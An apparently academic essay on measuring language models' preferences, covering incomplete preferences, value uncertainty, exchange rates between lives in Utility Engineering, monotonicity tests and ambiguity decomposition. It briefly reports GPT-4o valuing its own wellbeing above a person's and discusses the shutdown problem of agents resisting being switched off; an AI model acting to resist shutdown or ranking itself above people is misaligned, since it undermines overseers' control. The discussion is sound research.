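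Hare's puzzle shows that knowing an agent's preferences are incomplete doesn't settle what it will do. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide which of two closed boxes gets A and which gets B, then improves whatever is in the left box by 1. Hare asks whether an agent with no preference between A and B should take the left box, and offers two competing ways to extend standard decision theory.

After heads, the left box holds A+ and the right box holds B. After tails, the left box holds an improved B and the right box holds A. On the example's standard that favours A, the left box is ahead by 11 after heads and behind by 9 after tails, an average of +1. On the standard that favours B, it is behind by 9 after heads and ahead by 11 after tails, which also averages +1. One answer, which Hare calls prospectism, is that the agent must take the left box because it is ahead on average by both standards.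 The other answer is that the agent may take either box, because whichever way the coin landed, it would have no preference between their contents if it looked inside.

A model that followed prospectism would always take the left box, even if it split its choices between A+ and B when it could see them. The unsure model that picks whichever option is more likely to be better would split its choices in both cases, because the left box is better in two of the four equally likely combinations of coin and view. The box test can therefore distinguish these two models, while the plain improvement test can't. It would not distinguish the second model from one with incomplete preferences that followed the alternative to prospectism in Hare's dilemma.

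### Splits that survive an improvement for other reasons

A language model could also rank every pair, be certain of its values, and still seem to ignore a small improvement. This follows from Natenzon's learning model, in which similar options are easier to compare. In the case with a utility gap of 0.35 and uncorrelated errors, the language model picks A over B in 60% of its answers. Suppose A+ is better than A by 0.1, and the errors for A and A+ have a correlation of 0.999 because the two are almost the same programme. The language model then picks A+ over A in 99% of its answers, but picks A+ over B in only 62%. Anyone who saw these three shares would probably conclude that the language model was insensitive to mild sweetening.

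Small samples make this worse, because an incomplete preference shows up as no change in the model's choices when one option is slightly improved, and small samples often hide real changes. If ordinary noise turns a gap of 0.4 into a 60% share for A, improving A by 0.2 should raise its share to about 65%. A researcher would need nearly 1,700 answers to each question to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level. The twenty answers per pair that are common in this field are too few to distinguish a model that ignores the improvement from one that responds to it as expected.

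The philosopher Elliott Thornley defines a "preferential gap" by its insensitivity to small changes. An agent has such a gap between two options if it lacks a preference between them and still lacks one after some improvement or worsening of either. Lacking a preference here means sometimes choosing one option and sometimes the other. Thornley uses the idea in work on the shutdown problem, which is how to design useful artificial agents that won't resist being switched off. The hope is that an agent with preferential gaps between earlier and later shutdown would not give anything up to change the timing.

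By this definition, an agent that picks one option 60% of the time, and still does after one of the options is improved, lacks a preference whatever the cause. This covers Natenzon's agent and the unsure agent that picks the option more likely to be better. That is reasonable for Thornley's purpose, since an engineer who wants an agent to leave the off switch alone cares mainly about what it does. But a foundation couldn't use the definition to find out whether its grant-sorting model is torn between the options, ignorant of its own values or merely noisy.

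In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) attribute deliberate randomising by human subjects to indifference, incomplete preferences and hedging. Hedging makes sense when the odds are unknown. If an urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportions, tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on gives exactly an even chance of winning. In experiments by Cettolin and Riedl, about half of the subjects behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, and mistakes, regret aversion and distorted probabilities could not explain the pattern. Cettolin and Riedl attribute it to subjects holding a range of probabilities ("multiple priors") instead of a single one. So an agent's beliefs can make its preferences incomplete even when its values are complete. Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, define separate measures for incompleteness in beliefs and in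 tastes. A prompt about malaria and school meals that leaves the facts open would mix the two kinds of incompleteness.

### What it would be worth to find out

Value uncertainty and near-ties differ most clearly in the value of an answer. Let g be the utility gap in favour of A, which depends on which view is right. For an agent that maximises expected utility, learning the right view before choosing is worth

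$$E[\max(g,0)] - \max(E[g],0)$$

where E is the average over the views. The left-hand term is what the agent expects if it can choose after learning the answer, and the right-hand term is what it expects if it has to choose now. Both are measured relative to always taking B.

In the example, g is 10 or −10 with equal probability. An agent that knows the answer takes A when g is 10, gaining 10, and B when g is −10, gaining 0, for an average of 5. An agent that doesn't know averages 0 whichever option it picks, so the answer is worth 5, half the amount at stake. After the improvement to A, g is 11 or −9 and the answer is worth 5.5 − 1 = 4.5, so it is still valuable even though an agent without it now picks A+ every time. In a sure near-tie, where A is certainly better by 0.4, no answer could change the choice, and the formula gives 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.

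An agent that is unsure which outcome is better can have the same choice share as one that slightly prefers malaria. If the unsure agent gives equal weight to two views, one putting malaria ahead by 10.4 units and the other putting it behind by 9.6, the expected gap is 0.4 units in malaria's favor. With the same noise as before, both agents pick malaria 60% of the time. But the unsure agent should be willing to give up as much as 4.8 units to find out which view is right, while the agent with the slight preference should give up nothing.

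The contrast also helps clarify incomplete preferences. If a model has two standards that rank the outcomes differently, and neither is the correct one, there is no answer for it to find. An argument might lead it to adopt a ranking, but that would change its preferences rather than inform it about them.

The choice rule also affects whether an agent will give up 2 units to get the answer. An agent that always picks the option more likely to be better has no clear preference. Without the answer, it has an even chance of picking the better programme anyway, in which case getting the answer would have left it 2 units worse off, and an even chance of picking the worse one, in which case getting the answer would have left it 8 units better off. It counts these cases equally despite their different sizes, so it may refuse information that an expected-utility maximiser would consider well worth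 the 2 units.

To test this, researchers would need to offer the model something that counts as learning which view is right. If the model is supposed to apply a foundation's priorities, the obvious candidate is a ruling from the foundation in exchange for a slightly smaller grant. It is harder to say what counts when the values are the model's own. More time to reflect might, but a model that has learned in training to ask for clarification could request more time on every question, even when it is certain the options are tied. The model must also prefer to keep what it gives up in exchange, and the facts must be settled, because factual uncertainty makes information valuable in the same way.

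### Improving outcomes in seven steps

The closest experiment on language models is a seven-step test by Ajayi and colleagues, based on Hare's idea. They reason that a model that prefers A to B should, except in unusual cases, also prefer an improved A to B. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each original outcome by varying a single property, making a series of seven. After an audit, 100 series remained. Each model compared every outcome in these series with 30 statements, answering 20 times per pair, and so produced about 420,000 answers.

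Each series has one curve of seven shares for every comparison statement, and the monotonicity score is the percentage of these 3,000 curves that never fall. Ajayi and colleagues also counted the curves with a statistically significant upward trend. Six models took the test with reasoning both off and on:

| Model | Curves that never fall, reasoning off | Reasoning on | Curves with a significant upward trend, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
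|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning raised the monotonicity score in five of the six models, by as much as 33 percentage points, but it made significant upward trends rarer in all six. Ajayi and colleagues take the higher scores as evidence that reasoning makes preferences more coherent. However, a curve that stays at 0% or 100% can't fall, so it passes the monotonicity test even if the improvements don't affect the model's choices. Opus 4.6 with reasoning has the highest monotonicity score and the fewest upward trends, and its average curves are notably flat. Some of the gain may therefore come from more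 one-sided choices, in which the comparison statement matters so much that the model's choice stays the same across all seven versions of the other outcome.

If falls at different steps were independent, the overall average of 59.5% would mean that the share dropped at only about one step in twelve. The curves mostly go in the expected direction. A line that never falls accounts for most of the variation in a typical curve, with an average R² of 0.93, although this measure also allowed for downward lines. In 95% of cases, knowing the step helped predict choices left out of the fitting.

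Value uncertainty could explain the falls only if the model's probabilities for the two views changed with the wording, for example if one version of an outcome emphasized fairness and the next emphasized prosperity. If the probabilities stay the same, improving A can only raise its expected utility and the probability that it is the better option, so neither rule would make the model choose A less often.

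Ajayi and colleagues find some support for a link with contested values. With reasoning off, 38% of curves about personal freedom and 40% of those about religion passed, against 68% for life and species. They suggest that the models reproduce real disagreement in their training text. The evidence for this is thin, since there are only three series about personal freedom, one about religion, and four about life and species.

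An incomplete preference could also produce the falls. Suppose a model doesn't rank A against B and settles each prompt by some arbitrary feature of the wording. At temperature 0 it would give nearly the same answer every time, so the choice would look decisive. It might then pick A over B, A+ over A, and B over A+. Ajayi and colleagues count this pattern as incoherent because they treat each reliable choice as a preference. On Hare's account, an agent could have good reason to pick A+ over A without its other two choices reflecting any preference.

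The audit was meant to rule out a simpler explanation, that the steps were unclear. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged 146 series using three checks, two of which tested the order. In one, it compared every two versions of an outcome side by side, and a series passed if at least 95% of the answers matched the intended order; 123 did. In the other, GPT-5.5 had to put the seven shuffled versions in exactly the right order, which it did for 109 series. These results make it unlikely that the order of the retained versions was unclear. The tested models mostly agreed with that order too. GPT-5.4 without reasoning picked the better of two versions 99% of the time when it saw them together, although only 41% of its curves passed.

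The remaining check asked whether each step changed only the intended property. Of the 146 series, 9 passed, 22 failed, and 115 were inconclusive. Ajayi and colleagues kept the inconclusive ones because they wanted strong evidence before dropping a series. At least 91 of the final 100 must therefore be inconclusive, and in those a "better" version may also have added something that a model dislikes.

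The audit also can't show that a step was large enough to matter. A model may readily rank version five above version four when comparing them directly, yet treat them as equivalent when comparing each with an unrelated event. Any small effect of the wording could then lower the share. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that some neighbouring steps may be indistinguishable to the models.

The falls are good evidence that comparisons between unrelated outcomes are too unstable to detect small improvements reliably, but they don't show that the underlying values are incoherent. The hardest explanation to dismiss is that some steps weren't clear improvements. A follow-up could use outcomes that differ only in quantity, such as the *Utility Engineering* series from receiving $1 to receiving $100 million. Ajayi and colleagues left those outcomes out because they wanted changes in quality, but with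 sums of money there would be little doubt that the larger one is better and that nothing else had changed.

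## When does a choice between outcomes reflect beliefs about what they lead to?

Most of the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues wrote are less specific than a sum of money. "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" could come true because poor countries grew faster, or because statisticians lowered the poverty line. To weigh this against another outcome, a model needs some estimate of which cause is more likely.

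### Desirability as an average

In most versions of decision theory, as in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an agent uses its beliefs when it compares the expected utilities of its actions. This separates beliefs from values only if each outcome settles everything the agent cares about, which a six-word sentence can't do.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dropped this requirement in *The Logic of Decision*, which first appeared in 1965. Jeffrey gives a utility, called desirability, to any proposition, meaning anything that can be true or false. If $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are the different ways in which a proposition A could be true, its desirability is

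$$U(A) = \sum_i P(w_i \mid A)\, U(w_i)$$

where $P(w_i \mid A)$ is the probability the agent gives to $w_i$ on the supposition that A is true.

Suppose a decline in poverty is worth 100 if it comes from economic growth and 0 if it comes from a change in the poverty line, and a cure for Alzheimer's disease is worth 70. An agent that is 90% sure a decline would come from growth gives the decline a desirability of 90 and prefers it to the cure. A second agent has the same values but thinks the two explanations are equally likely, so it gives the decline a desirability of 50 and prefers the cure. A researcher who saw only their choices could easily conclude that the second agent cares less about poverty.

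On this account, preferring one proposition to another is like preferring to hear one piece of news rather than another, and this preference can differ from what the agent would choose to do. Suppose an ordinary day at a hospital is worth 0, a fire that everyone escapes is worth −20, and a fire that kills ten patients is worth −100. News that firefighters rescued ten patients from the hospital has a desirability of −20, because it also implies that there was a fire. An agent expecting an ordinary day would rather hear that it had won $10. But if the hospital is already burning and the agent can save the patients, saving them is better by 80, and taking the $10 instead would be monstrous.

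The standard prompt is worded to elicit the first kind of preference, because it describes the options as observations. An observation is evidence, so the state it implies includes whatever else it makes probable. Nothing in the prompt indicates that the model can bring about one option, or that picking A prevents B. Two of the team's experiments provide evidence on whether models follow this wording.

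### Evidence that fitted utilities contain beliefs

If a model follows the wording, a broad outcome should be worth the average of the narrower outcomes it covers. For two propositions that cannot both be true, Jeffrey's formula becomes

$$U(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)\,U(A) + P(B)\,U(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}$$

Mazeika and colleagues tested this with what they call implicit lotteries, uncertain scenarios whose probabilities the model has to work out for itself. (They also ran lotteries with stated odds.) One scenario is that a Democrat wins the US presidency in 2028, which covers a win by any Democratic candidate. Suppose there are two possible candidates, the model values their wins at 1.0 and 0.5, and it thinks that if a Democrat wins, there is a 60% chance it will be the first. A Democratic win should then be worth 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 to the model. If the model came to think that this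 chance was only 20%, the value would drop to 0.6, even if its opinion of each candidate stayed the same.

The fitted utilities came closer to these averages in more capable models. The correlation between the error and a model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, was −0.68. I would not rely on this result alone, because an average always lies between its highest and lowest parts. If a model values all the Democrats about equally, almost any set of beliefs gives roughly the right average. A utility function also fits less capable models' choices less well, which would increase their error even if they averaged correctly.

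The team's 20 two-step Markov processes are more informative. Each has two starting states, two final states, and a probability of getting from each start to each end. One scenario is about working hard for a promotion. Suppose hard work leads to promotion 70% of the time and slacking 20% of the time. If a promotion is worth 1, no promotion is worth 0, and working hard matters only as a means to promotion, then hard work should be worth 0.7 and slacking 0.2.

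Mazeika and colleagues looked for two rewards, one for each final state, that would reproduce the model's utilities for all four states. They call the remaining error the instrumentality loss. A good fit isn't guaranteed, because only two rewards are used to fit four utilities. The loss fell substantially as models became more capable.

They then replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, such as hard work making a promotion less likely, and the loss was much higher. In the example, if we swap the 70% and the 20% but keep the utilities at 1, 0, 0.7 and 0.2, even the best pair of rewards misses the utility of each starting state by about 0.4. So the utilities fit realistic assumptions about what hard work leads to better than unrealistic ones.

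This is the paper's best evidence that fitted utilities contain beliefs, but association could produce much the same pattern. "Working hard" and "promotion" tend to appear in approving sentences. A model that rated outcomes by how good they sound would give hard work a utility close to that of promotion, and slacking a utility close to that of no promotion. Its utilities would then fit the realistic probabilities better than the reversed ones. To rule this out, a researcher would have to change what the model believes an outcome leads to, keep the outcome's wording the same, and check whether the outcome's utility changes.

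### Incomplete scenarios

Survey researchers have the same problem with people. They often ask respondents to choose between hypothetical products, usually with less information than respondents would have in a real choice. In 1999 the economist Charles Manski proposed asking respondents how likely they would be to choose each option, instead of asking for a single choice. *Capturing preferences under incomplete scenarios using elicited choice probabilities* (2011) describes the proposal as a way to handle uncertainty caused by incomplete descriptions of the options. Blass, Lach and Manski developed the method in *Using Elicited Choice Probabilities to Estimate Random Utility Models* (2010) and were the first to apply it, using it to study people's preferences for a reliable electricity supply.

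Suppose a household can pay extra for a supply with fewer outages. The survey leaves out how long the remaining outages last and what time of day they come, but the household expects to learn these things before any real decision. If it gives a 60% probability to paying extra, it means that it would pay in 60% of the ways the missing facts could turn out. With the usual logit assumption, its answer q satisfies

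$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{v - c}{s}$$

where v is what the reliable supply is worth to it in dollars a month, c is the extra cost, and s measures how much the missing facts could matter.

The researcher can estimate v and s separately by varying the cost. Say the household answers 69% when the reliable supply costs nothing extra, 60% at $10 and 50% at $20. The answer reaches 50% where the cost equals the value, so reliability is worth $20 to this household. For a second household that also values reliability at $20, but for which the missing facts matter twice as much, the answers would be 60%, 55% and 50%, changing more slowly with the cost. A single answer of 60% could come from either household, but the whole series distinguishes them.

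(An answer of 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds, so the researcher has to substitute some less extreme number. Blass and colleagues favour an estimator based on absolute rather than squared errors, which makes the exact substitute matter less.)

The method removes the spread that missing facts create, but it doesn't remove the effect of every belief. If the household assumes that the more expensive supply comes with better customer service, its answer will reach 50% at more than $20. The estimate of v will then include the value of the service the household expects, just as desirability does in Jeffrey's theory.

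A model's choice share also differs from an elicited probability. The household states its 60% once, allowing for facts it expects to learn later. A model's 60% share is counted from many separate answers, and the standard prompt gives the model no reason to expect more information. Asking the model how likely it would be to pick A once it knew the missing details would be a closer equivalent, although models' stated beliefs don't always match the beliefs behind their decisions.

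### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

Missing details matter a great deal for one of the most alarming results in the work of Mazeika and colleagues. They had GPT-4o compare outcomes in which various numbers of people from various countries survive a terminal illness. For each country X they fitted a curve to the utilities,

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

where N is the number of people. They then used the curves to calculate exchange rates, meaning how many people from one country are worth as much to the model as one person from another. They report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and they describe such rates as "morally concerning biases".

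Suppose instead that a model cares only about the total number of years that people gain, and values every year equally wherever people live. It believes that the Japanese patients have 40 years left and the American patients 20. If L is the number of years per person, the utility of saving N people is

$$a \ln(N L) + c = a \ln N + (a \ln L + c)$$

which has the same form as the fitted curve. The two countries differ only in the last bracket, so the exchange rate is 40/20 = 2. The model treats two Americans as equal to one Japanese person without any preference between the countries. Someone who offered it one year of life in either country would find it exactly indifferent.

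If the model believed that Japanese patients had 40 years left to live and American patients had 20, that would still leave a factor of five unexplained in a 10-to-1 rate. To explain all of it, the model would have to believe the figures were about 40 years and 4. Even 40 and 20 overstates the difference. Life expectancy at birth is about 84 years in Japan and 79 in the United States, a ratio of 1.06. The ratio is higher among people who are already old, but it stays well below 2. Japan also has the older population, so its patients would probably be older, which would reduce the difference or reverse it.

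The order of the other countries is a bigger problem for this explanation. GPT-4o values lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States, but life expectancy in Pakistan is about ten years lower than in either of the other two. Factual errors are unlikely to explain this order. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models which country has the higher life expectancy in every pair drawn from 15 countries. Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ranked Japan first and Nigeria last. The study didn't include GPT-4o, but it would be surprising if that model did much worse.

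GPT-4o also traded about ten Christian lives for one atheist life, where no plausible belief about remaining years comes close. And in another of the experiments by Mazeika and colleagues, the outcomes stated the benefit in quality-adjusted life years, a unit equal to one year in full health. GPT-4o still valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. A belief about how long the beneficiary will live can't explain this, since the outcome fixes the number of years. (Other beliefs might still matter, including whether the model thinks an AI can have a year of full health at all.)

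A different belief better explains Pakistan's position. Suppose saving a life is worth 100 everywhere, but the model thinks that a patient in one country has an 80% chance of surviving anyway and a patient in another has a 20% chance. News that the first patient survived is then worth 0.2 × 100 = 20 more than the model expected, and the same news about the second is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80 more. That gives a 4-to-1 rate in favour of the country with worse health care. This belief explains little about Japan and the United States, because the model would have to think that American patients are far more likely to survive than Japanese patients. Enough such beliefs could explain almost any order of countries after the fact, so it takes experiments to find out which beliefs matter.

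The size of a rate is also a poor guide to preference strength. If the slope a is the same for two countries, the number of Americans worth one Japanese person is

$$N = e^{(b_J - b_{US})/a}$$

so a 10-to-1 rate means that the utility gap between equal numbers of people is 2.3 times the slope. Suppose the combined spread in the Thurstonian model is 1. With a slope of 1, the model would choose one Japanese person over one American 99% of the time. With a slope of 0.2 it would do so only 68% of the time, and the rate would still be ten to one. A model that pays little attention to the numbers can turn a mild lean into a shocking exchange rate.

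### Stating what the prompt leaves open

The obvious test is to add the missing details to the outcomes. The table gives the exchange rates, in American lives per Japanese life, that three models would show if the prompt specified how many years the survivors have left.

| Beliefs and values of the model | Years unstated | 30 years each | 20 in Japan, 40 in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes 40 and 20 years, values every year equally | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
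| Believes 40 and 20 years, values Japanese years five times as much | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Ignores years, values Japanese lives ten times as much | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The last column is useful because a model that overlooks the added details would give the same rate throughout, as would a model that ignores years on principle. A researcher could tell these apart by asking separately whether the model prefers to give one person 40 years rather than 20. The outcomes should also specify the patients' age and health, whether anyone depends on them, and what happens to them otherwise.

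Part of this has been tried. In a re-run of the team's published code with GPT-4o, each option gave the fate of both groups, so that one option might have 600 Americans surviving and 500 Japanese people dying, and the other the reverse. The rates moved much closer to one:

| Exchange rate | Original wording | Both fates stated |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.87 | 1.21 |
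| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The evidence that GPT-4o was relying on beliefs about who would survive anyway is mixed. This result fits that idea, because once both fates are fixed, the patients with an 80% chance and those with a 20% chance are each worth the full 100, and the 4-to-1 rate becomes 1-to-1. But another variant specified people "who would otherwise die", which should have had the same effect, and it reportedly left the utilities largely unchanged. Beliefs about survival also shouldn't differ much between Christians and atheists, yet the exchange rate between them fell the most.

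A steeper slope may be a better explanation. If stating both fates made GPT-4o's choices more sensitive to the numbers, every rate would shrink towards one, even if the utility gaps between groups stayed the same. Tripling the slope would turn 6.2 into 1.8, 1.87 into 1.2 and 5.9 into 1.8. The first two are close to the re-run's results, and the third is somewhat too high. Three rates are too few to confirm or rule out this explanation, and the new wording doesn't mention remaining years, so it can't test the belief about them.

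Trhlik and colleagues come closer to testing it. Their 50 outcomes include both averting one death and adding one year of life, in each of seven regions. If regional differences in a model's preferences come from beliefs about how long survivors will live, those differences should appear for averted deaths but not for added life-years. They have released their data, so anyone can make this comparison. A difference that remained for life-years would be harder to explain by the model's beliefs, although it might still believe that a year is healthier or happier in one region than in another.

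The main question was whether a model's utilities depend on the task it is doing. Each model answered the same questions with no other task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, with up to 768 tokens of reasoning before each choice. The ranking of outcomes barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. The ratio between two outcomes' utilities was much less stable. For the median pair, the highest ratio in any context was 2.47 times the lowest.

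Noise inflates that figure somewhat, because the highest of five noisy estimates always exceeds the lowest. The typical difference between two contexts was a factor of 1.55. Trhlik and colleagues divide one utility by another, with "no change" set to zero, so their figure also isn't an exchange rate in the earlier sense. The 10-to-1 figure is a number of people read off a logarithmic curve, where doubling the number of people doesn't double the utility, so 2.47 and 10 are not on the same scale.

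Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether a new context changes a model's preferences or its guess about what the user expects. It may also change the model's beliefs about the world, or at least the beliefs it acts on. Their question about life expectancy has a factual answer, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers differed significantly between the two contexts in six of the ten pairs. Qwen3-30B's answers differed significantly in none, although its ranking of the human-life outcomes was the least stable of the five models', with a correlation of only 0.42 between the two contexts that differed most. Shifting beliefs about life expectancy therefore can't fully explain why valuations of human lives depend on the context, and they seem to explain little of the instability in Qwen's ranking.

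## How much of a split can unclear wording explain?

The sentence "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" is ambiguous. If the rate is 30%, it could fall to 27%, a tenth lower, or to 20%, ten percentage points lower. A model can be unsure which is meant however much information it has about poverty, but whoever wrote the sentence could say which they meant. Whether growth or a new poverty line caused the decline is a question of fact, which the writer may not be able to answer.

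Sometimes the writer had no definite meaning in mind. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, left open whether the "you" in "You receive a kayak" is the language model or a person in its place. People also overlook ambiguities in their own questions. *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (Ziletti and D'Ambrosi, 2026) gives the example of a medical researcher who asks how many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis. The question could refer to age now or at diagnosis, and the two counts may differ.

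### Splitting the entropy

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, developed a way to measure how much of the variation in a model's answers comes from ambiguity. They first released it in 2023, for factual questions such as "Who is the president of this country?" It has three steps:

1. A language model writes several clarifications, each of which settles what the question leaves open ("This country" refers to the US).
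2. The model under study answers the question repeatedly with each clarification attached.
3. The researchers average the answers over the clarifications and work out how much of the variation comes from differences between clarifications.

They measure variation by entropy. For two answers with shares p and 1 − p, it is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 0 bits when the answers are unanimous and 1 bit when they split evenly. If Y is the answer and C the clarification, the total entropy divides into two parts:

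$$H(Y) = I(Y;C) + E_C\big[H(Y \mid C)\big]$$

The term I(Y;C), called mutual information, is how much knowing the clarification reduces uncertainty about the answer on average. The other term is the average entropy left in the answer once the clarification is known.

Suppose the question about malaria and school meals leaves open whether the million dollars is a single payment or comes every year. A model might favour malaria if it assumes a single payment, because mosquito nets last for several years, and school meals if it assumes yearly payments, because children need to eat every term. Suppose also that the two readings are equally likely, and that the model picks malaria 95% of the time under the first and 25% of the time under the second. It would then pick malaria 60% of the time overall.

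The total entropy is H(0.60) = 0.97 bits. The entropy is 0.29 bits for the single payment and 0.81 bits for the yearly one, an average of 0.55 bits. The unclear wording accounts for the other 0.42 bits, or 43% of the total.

Unclear wording can, in principle, explain the whole split. If the single payment were the right reading with probability 0.6, and the model always picked malaria for a single payment and school meals for yearly ones, malaria's share would still be 60%, and no entropy would remain once the reading was known.

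These calculations use the average over the clarified questions, which can differ from how often the model picks malaria when asked the original question. For example, a model that always assumes a single payment would pick malaria 95% of the time on the original question. A researcher should therefore check that the average matches the rate on the original question before attributing an observed 60% to ambiguity.

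They could also disagree because the model considers both readings at once. As in Jeffrey's theory, it might average each option's value over the readings and then choose. If scores rise linearly with utilities, shares of 95% and 25% at temperature 1 correspond to score gaps of 2.94 and −1.10. Their average is 0.92, which gives malaria a share of 72%. A model that switches between readings would pick malaria 60% of the time, and a few hundred answers to each version would usually be enough to tell the two apart.

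### What remains is not preference strength

On factual questions, Hou and colleagues treat the remaining entropy as an estimate of the model's lack of knowledge. This assumes that ambiguity is the only other source of variation, and they acknowledge that their interpretation "diverges from the traditional definition". The assumption is much less plausible for a choice between outcomes. Even when the wording is clear, answers can split because of uncertainty about facts or values, an incomplete preference or sampling noise.

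Entropy also doesn't depend on which option the model picks more often. If the model picked malaria 75% of the time for yearly payments, instead of 25%, the remaining entropy would still be 0.55 bits, but the model would favour malaria on both readings rather than a different programme on each.

The result also depends on the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the same score gaps would give shares of 99.7% and 10%. The total entropy would be 0.99 bits, of which 0.75 bits would come from the wording. The wording would then account for 75% of the entropy instead of 43%, although neither the question nor the model's preferences have changed. Hou and colleagues sampled at 0.5, while most of the *Utility Engineering* experiments used 1.0, so a figure from one setting can't be applied to the other.

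### Who writes the clarifications

The method detects only ambiguities that the clarifications address. The table shows three pairs of clarifications for the same question, each with equal weights and an average share of 60%.

| What the clarifications settle | Malaria's share under each | Entropy attributed to wording | Entropy remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single payment or yearly payments | 95%, 25% | 0.42 bits | 0.55 bits |
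| Programmes in Kenya or in Uganda | 60%, 60% | 0.00 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Malaria money well spent or wasted | 99%, 21% | 0.56 bits | 0.41 bits |

The clarifications about Kenya and Uganda make no difference to this model, so the method would miss the ambiguity about payments. The last pair gives information about how the grant will turn out instead of clarifying the question, so the method would count uncertainty about facts as ambiguity. A researcher who saw only the 0.56 bits would conclude that the question needed rewording, when the model needed better evidence about the programme.

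In Hou and colleagues' own tests, the choice of clarifications made a large difference. They tested whether their ambiguity score could pick out the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, a set of factual questions with human labels. They measured the chance that a random ambiguous question scores higher than a random clear one, so guessing gives 50%. With GPT-3.5 answering the questions, the result was 67.1% when a small Llama model wrote the clarifications, 71.7% when GPT-4 wrote them, and 89.8% when they came from the dataset itself.

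A choice between outcomes usually has no such list of known readings. The clarifying model also supplies the weight of each reading. If it gave the single payment a weight of 80%, the average share for malaria would be 81% instead of 60%, even though the model under study gave the same answers. It would be safer if the people who wrote the outcomes also wrote the clarifications, set the weights before seeing any answers, and left out anything that could be settled only by investigating the world.

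### Looking for the cause in the answers

Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, examine a model's answers to find the cause of a split, without rewording the question. When they asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, some answers gave Arthur Meighen, with a note that he took office in July, and others gave Robert Borden, with a note that he served until July. The facts in these answers are consistent, but the answers are based on different readings of "in 1920".

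The team collected ten answers per question and kept the questions with an entropy above 0.89. (If this is in bits, as their averages suggest, a six–four split between two answers just passes and a seven–three split just fails.) OpenAI's o1-mini then read the ten answers and blamed the disagreement on an ambiguous question, missing knowledge, or both. To test these labels, the team clarified every question, collected ten new answers, and measured how far the entropy fell:

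| Cause according to o1-mini | Llama-3-8B, AmbigQA | GPT-3.5, AmbigQA | Llama-3-8B, OpenBookQA | GPT-3.5, OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | 37.1% | 42.1% | 67.1% | 27.7% |
| Both | 28.1% | 32.3% | 53.8% | 23.8% |
| Missing knowledge | 24.3% | 30.2% | 51.7% | 23.7% |

(OpenBookQA is a set of elementary science questions with multiple-choice answers.)

The order is the same in every column, so the labels carry some information, but they don't separate the causes cleanly. Clarification should do little for a model that lacks a fact, yet entropy in the cases with that label fell by at least 65% as much as for ambiguous questions. Nan and colleagues suggest that the extra wording helps the model understand the question. Part of the fall may also come from how the questions were selected, because questions picked for an unusually varied set of ten answers tend to give a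 less varied set the next time. The team had no independent record of the true causes to check the labels against.

The method has a more basic limitation for forced choices, because twelve As and eight Bs contain no reasons for o1-mini to read. The model being tested would have to explain each choice, and explaining can change the choice.

A confident "A" doesn't show that the wording was clear to the model. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, find that models can often recognise an ambiguous question when asked about it, but otherwise answer as if it had one meaning. Asking the model directly is not always reliable either. When Hou and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 how likely a question was to be ambiguous, its answers were barely better than chance, at 55.0%, although that is an old model.

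### When the question has no right answer

Other recent work improves the measurement for factual questions, but much of the improvement depends on those questions having right answers. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi separate how much answers vary between interpretations of a question from how much they vary within one interpretation, which they call instability. They gave five models AmbigQA questions together with the dataset's interpretations. Among questions whose answers varied a lot overall, the models were right 56.6% of the time when instability was low and 21.1% when it was high. Varied answers are thus often harmless when they come from different interpretations, but instability is a warning that the model doesn't know the answer.

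In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) find that varied answers predict errors well when a question is clear but poorly when it is ambiguous. Anyone using a split as a sign of ignorance should therefore account for unclear wording first.

Ambiguity also matters only if the model has access to more than one reading. The question "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" has different answers for the 1967 and 2016 films, but a model that knows only the later film can give only one. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) distinguish the ambiguity in a question itself from the part that a particular model can act on. When they tested existing methods on the second kind, most did little better than guessing.

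Tang and colleagues' own method, CircleClar, has a model list possible answers, write a clarification that would make each one correct, and then answer the clarified questions. It keeps the answers that the model reliably gives again. This works for the snake question because each film has one correct answer, and they require a valid clarification to have exactly one. In a choice between grants, the model could write a clarification for either answer by making the other programme sound worse. To make "school meals" correct, it could write that the malaria charity is a fraud. It would then reliably choose school meals, and CircleClar would keep that answer without having found any ambiguity in the original question.

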